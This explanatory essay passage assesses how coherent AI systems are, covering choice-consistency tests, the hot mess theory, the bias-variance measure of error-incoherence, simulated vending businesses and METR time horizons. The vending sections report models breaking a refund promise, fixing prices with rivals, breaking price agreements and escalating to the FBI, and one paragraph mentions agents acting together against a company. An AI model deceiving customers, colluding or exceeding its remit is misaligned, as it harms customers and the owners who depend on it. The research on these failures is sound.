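The first two columns of scores are directly comparable, and the model was more consistent in all four versions. The third column gives the model's scores when the researchers stated prices in points per unit instead of units per point, for example "half a point buys one unit" instead of "one point buys two units". The budgets were the same, but the model's scores fell sharply, and in two of the versions its purchases hardly responded to prices. Its scores also fell when it had to pick one of eleven combinations instead of dividing the points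 freely. Other participants' scores fell by less under the same two changes.

Even in this comparison, the 100 model results come from one model that took the test repeatedly, so they are closer to one person's results on 100 days than to results from 100 people.

Chen and colleagues also compare the model with people in earlier studies, whose scores averaged 0.918. The prices, goods and instructions differed, so the scores are not directly comparable. For example, the Dutch participants averaged 0.881, while the Americans averaged 0.980 on the similar task with two risky assets. That gap is more than five times the gap between the Americans and the model.

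The test was also fairly easy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, choices can't form a longer cycle unless two of them contradict each other, so the test can't detect an agent whose only fault is a cycle of three choices, like the coffee drinker's. *Revealed Rationality* also describes a 2025 study in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results from such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice.

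The moral judgements allow a looser comparison with people. Wasson and colleagues based their test on an earlier study in which most people ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Four of the five models matched this ranking, but only after averaging. The earlier researchers also had to estimate people's probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly.

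Ajayi and colleagues tested only models on their ladders, so we can't tell from GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% whether it is more or less coherent than a person. Each ladder involves 4,200 questions, and a person who answered them all would probably contradict herself too.

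## Coherence and performance in AI systems on long tasks

In a questionnaire, a language model makes one choice at a time. On a task that takes hours or weeks, it also has to keep working towards the same result, keep track of what it has done and recover from its mistakes. According to Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, more intelligent systems should be less coherent in this sense, so they would waste a larger share of their ability.

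### The survey behind the hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory in 2023 with a small survey, whose design Hägele and colleagues describe. Four people chose 60 entries, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and organisations. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and each received the entries in a different random order.

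Raters tended to rank smarter entries as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, organisations and AI models. At the same level of judged intelligence, they considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The eleven raters knew him personally, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

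An entity can do well on one of these and badly on another. A charity that runs hospitals, schools and a lifeboat has no single goal, but its projects don't undermine each other. A man who joins a gym every January and quits every February has one clear goal but keeps undermining it.

The raters may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans. For example, Sohl-Dickstein writes that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so because we understand less of what crows do.

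### Capability and coherent effort

Even if smarter agents really are less coherent, they may still be better at reaching their goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that, roughly,

effectiveness = capability × share of capability applied coherently

The table applies this to two imaginary agents. In the last column, the rest of an agent's effort works against the goal instead of being wasted, as he assumed.

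| | Capability | Share applied coherently | Effectiveness | Effectiveness if the rest does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent agent | 40 | 90% | 36 | 32 |
| Messy agent | 100 | 60% | 60 | 20 |

The messy agent easily outperforms the coherent one under Sohl-Dickstein's formula, even though it wastes as much capability as the coherent agent has. But it loses if the 40% of its effort counted as wasted actually does harm. So it matters a great deal whether an incoherent agent spreads its effort across many projects, as the charity does, or spends part of it undoing its own work.

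The messy agent would do better if it became more coherent while its capability stayed the same. By the simple formula, raising its coherent share from 60% to 90% would raise its effectiveness from 60 to 90. It could also reach 90 by raising its capability to 150 and staying as messy as before. The better choice depends on how much time and resources each would take.

Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't predict who would win a real contest. Sohl-Dickstein offered the formula as a reason his survey might mislead people about risk, and he recommended measuring effectiveness directly.

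### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements of what models get wrong. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance on a set of tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and approaches 1 if its attempts scatter widely but are right on average.

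The arithmetic is simplest for a piece of software that either passes a test or fails it. If a model's code passes in a share p of its attempts, then

Error = 1 − p, Bias² = (1 − p)², Variance = p·(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so on a single test the error-incoherence equals the pass rate.

| | Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
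| Weaker model | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The stronger model fails one-eighth as often as the weaker one, and its results vary less. But its error-incoherence is much higher because its bias has fallen even faster than its variance.

A model can also have both low error and low error-incoherence across several tests. Suppose one model passes each of ten tests 90% of the time, while another always passes nine of them and always fails the tenth. Both have an average error of 0.10, but the second model's error-incoherence is zero. If the tests were jobs at a software company, the company could use the second model for nine of them and give the tenth to a person. With the first model, it would have to check all ten jobs every time.

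The team used four main kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science;
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the result;
- questionnaires about safety, with questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected;
- a toy problem in which small networks, which the team trained itself, had to move step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

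The main language models studied were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. All date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the work in every kind of task, whether the team measured length in words of reasoning, actions on a computer or steps in the toy problem. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

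The effect of size was less consistent.

| Setting | Total error in larger models | Error-incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy general-knowledge questions | Lower | Lower |
| Hardest general-knowledge questions | Lower | Level or higher, with a lot of noise |
| Toy problem | Lower | Higher |

The first two rows describe Qwen3. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In the toy problem, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. This is weak evidence about large language models, because the networks had at most five million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest Qwen3 model in the study had 32 billion.

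Hägele and colleagues also tested whether letting a model think for longer makes it less consistent. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. But when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question, its error-incoherence was much higher. The unusual length may be a result of the model struggling rather than the cause of its incoherence.

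Pooling attempts helped much more. The team collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, pooling has these effects:

| Attempts averaged | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
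| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% |

In this example, an agent becomes both more consistent and more accurate without any change to the model. Groups average out their members' random errors in the same way. A company can average sixteen answers to an exam question, but pooling is hard to use on many long tasks because the model takes actions along the way, such as emailing a supplier, that can't be averaged afterwards.

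### Objections to the measure

One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 100%, but it hardly ever fails, so the critic saw no reason to expect it to be bad at pursuing a dangerous goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that people would still be better off with such a model, because if it did pursue a goal nobody had trained into it, the goal would differ between runs and the model would not stick to it for long.

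The critic is right about goal attainment, which depends on the total error, not on how much of it comes from variance. Sohl-Dickstein's reply concerns what the model's rare failures would look like. The team later revised its online summary to clarify that the measure describes only the share of error that comes from variance.

A general drop in accuracy would not explain the main finding. In the software test example, a model that became less likely to pass each test would have lower error-incoherence. But the team found that software tasks with more actions had both more error and a larger share of variance. This answers another objection, that the finding is trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and so more of their error must come from random mistakes.

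It is harder to rule out that length is a proxy for some other feature of the questions. Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was much less consistent. A critic replied that a question may seem to have only one plausible answer after brief thought but several after longer thought. The inconsistency would then come from the question, not the model. Giving the same questions to people would help settle this, because they should show the same pattern if the critic is right.

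Others pointed out that varied behaviour isn't always a fault. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a novelist wants more than one idea for an ending. The measure makes sense only for tasks with a right answer, and the team limited its main measurements to those.

Critics also argued that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long tasks reliably. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this work reduces total error but puts no particular pressure on how that error divides between bias and variance. He considers the relation between model size and error-incoherence complicated, but the relation between length and error-incoherence extremely robust.

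On this basis, Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. In July 2026, however, several hundred AI agents acted together against an outside company, which looks more like the pursuit of a shared aim than an accident. Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for badly chosen training goals, which a model may pursue quite consistently.

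### Running a simulated business

Many real goals require a long series of decisions that are better or worse, rather than right or wrong like exam answers. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI testing company Andon Labs, tested language models on one such goal, making money from a simulated vending machine.

Each model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The final score was the model's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

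| | Average score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Two of the nine models that Backlund and Petersson tested beat the human participant on average, but the comparison is weak. The human result comes from one person who worked for five hours without preparation. That run covered 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest run lasted 222. Each model also had five runs, so it had more chances of a very bad one. A different participant might have changed the result, since an experienced shopkeeper might have beaten every model and another beginner might have lost money.

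All the models had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It announced that it was closing the business and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when a model's memory filled up.

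In its best run, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to much the same routine throughout, checking its balance every day, recording its sales and ordering more stock when it ran low. The best run of o3-mini included long stretches in which it only waited for the next day. Steadier runs therefore seem to have been more profitable. But a model that stops ordering stock is by definition both less steady and less profitable, so these runs can't show how much an equally skilled model would gain from steadiness alone.

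### Newer models and longer runs

Scores have risen quickly since then. Andon Labs' second version of the test lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds complications such as hostile suppliers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. In a later contest, three models ran competing machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These figures can't be compared with the person's $844, which came from a shorter and simpler test.

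The winners sometimes behaved badly. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar mattered. It also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. In the later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

A model that breaks a promise can still be acting consistently with the goal of making as much money as possible. Models in the test had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. A model that cheats customers to do this scores well on the test, but a shop owner who wants customers to come back would call it a failure. Pursuing the stated goal more coherently would not help that owner, who needs to state a better goal.

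*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger business. A model managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products. The simulated customers' tastes came from a real vending company's sales records. Each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan, regardless of the amount restocked.

The researchers compared five recent models with a simple program that set stock targets from the previous 30 days' sales, restocked each site once a week and tried small price changes. The last column shows the standard deviation between runs as a share of the average.

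| | Average final worth, in thousands of yuan | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% |
| Simple program | 211 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% |

All the models made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the program. GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were about equally consistent between runs, yet GPT-6.1 Sol earned roughly four times as much profit as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Consistency between runs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does. The figures for variation are rough because each model had only three runs in one simulated world. The program's figure comes from three differently seeded worlds, so it isn't strictly comparable with the models' figures.

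Shi and colleagues did not test any people, but the program is a reasonable stand-in for an organisation with sensible procedures, because a firm doesn't need a gifted manager to use a stock rule like the program's. The program isn't intelligent, but it beat four of the five models because it did a few useful things every week without fail.

Some of the models' mistakes were consistent too. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same four impossible requests five days later. In one run, Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, including one that wasn't selling and that it already had 2,158 units of. Other mistakes came from reacting too readily. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for visits to the same machine on two consecutive days and added only four items on the second.

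The models also didn't clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, their wealth grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues caution that the season and the stock had changed by then, so this doesn't prove that the models failed to learn.

The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, set prices much further from the most profitable ones than any other model did, but it chose good products and kept its machines full. Claude Sonnet 5.5 set the best prices and wasted the least stock, but its machines were empty on a quarter of all days, so on those days it had nothing to sell at those prices.

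### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let models run real shops, in trials called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model in the first phase could find suppliers, deal with customers' requests and manage stock, but failed to make a profit, partly because customers could exploit its discounts.

In the evidence on AI systems, these customers are the closest match to the trader in a money pump. But the losses don't show that the model's preferences were circular. Like Grace's assistant program, it may just have preferred agreeing to offers, which would also lose its owner money.

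The shop did better in the second phase, when the organisers introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The new roles might have made the business more coherent, or the newer model might have been better at running a shop.

A trial at a newspaper's offices went worse. One AI agent ran a kiosk while another acted as its chief executive, according to Futurism. The business started with $1,000 and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Giving an agent a supervisor doesn't guarantee that the two will pursue the goal more steadily, particularly if the same arguments can mislead both.

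### Time horizons and reliability

The shop trials cover one kind of work, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a broader set of tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on these tasks to measure how long each one is. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

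In METR's first results, from 2025, the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those they could complete 50% of the time. Models can now handle much longer tasks, but a model that completes five-hour tasks half the time may still be reliable enough to depend on only for much shorter ones.

Some gap between the two would exist even if a model's chance of failing never changed. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

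P(t) = 0.5^(t/60)

This gives an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, roughly a third of the 50% horizon. For a 99% chance of success, the task would have to take less than a minute. The larger gap in METR's first results suggests that length wasn't all that made tasks hard, and that the models also failed some fairly short ones.

A model's time horizon doesn't measure how consistent the model is. A model that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks may always succeed on the same half and always fail the rest, in which case its error-incoherence is zero. Or it may have an even chance on every task, in which case its error-incoherence is 50% if each task is scored as pass or fail. Only repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish these two cases.

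METR bases its task lengths on how long successful people took, but people also fail at some long tasks, so a model with a one-hour horizon is not necessarily as good as a person at one-hour tasks. A fair comparison would measure both success rates on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same opportunity to check the work.

A model can become able to complete longer tasks without any change in its preferences. Suppose a model can't undo its mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. A second model that also can't undo its mistakes, but gets each step right 99.9% of the time, has an even chance of completing 693 steps. The second model can complete a task ten times as long because it makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, even if its preferences are no more coherent.
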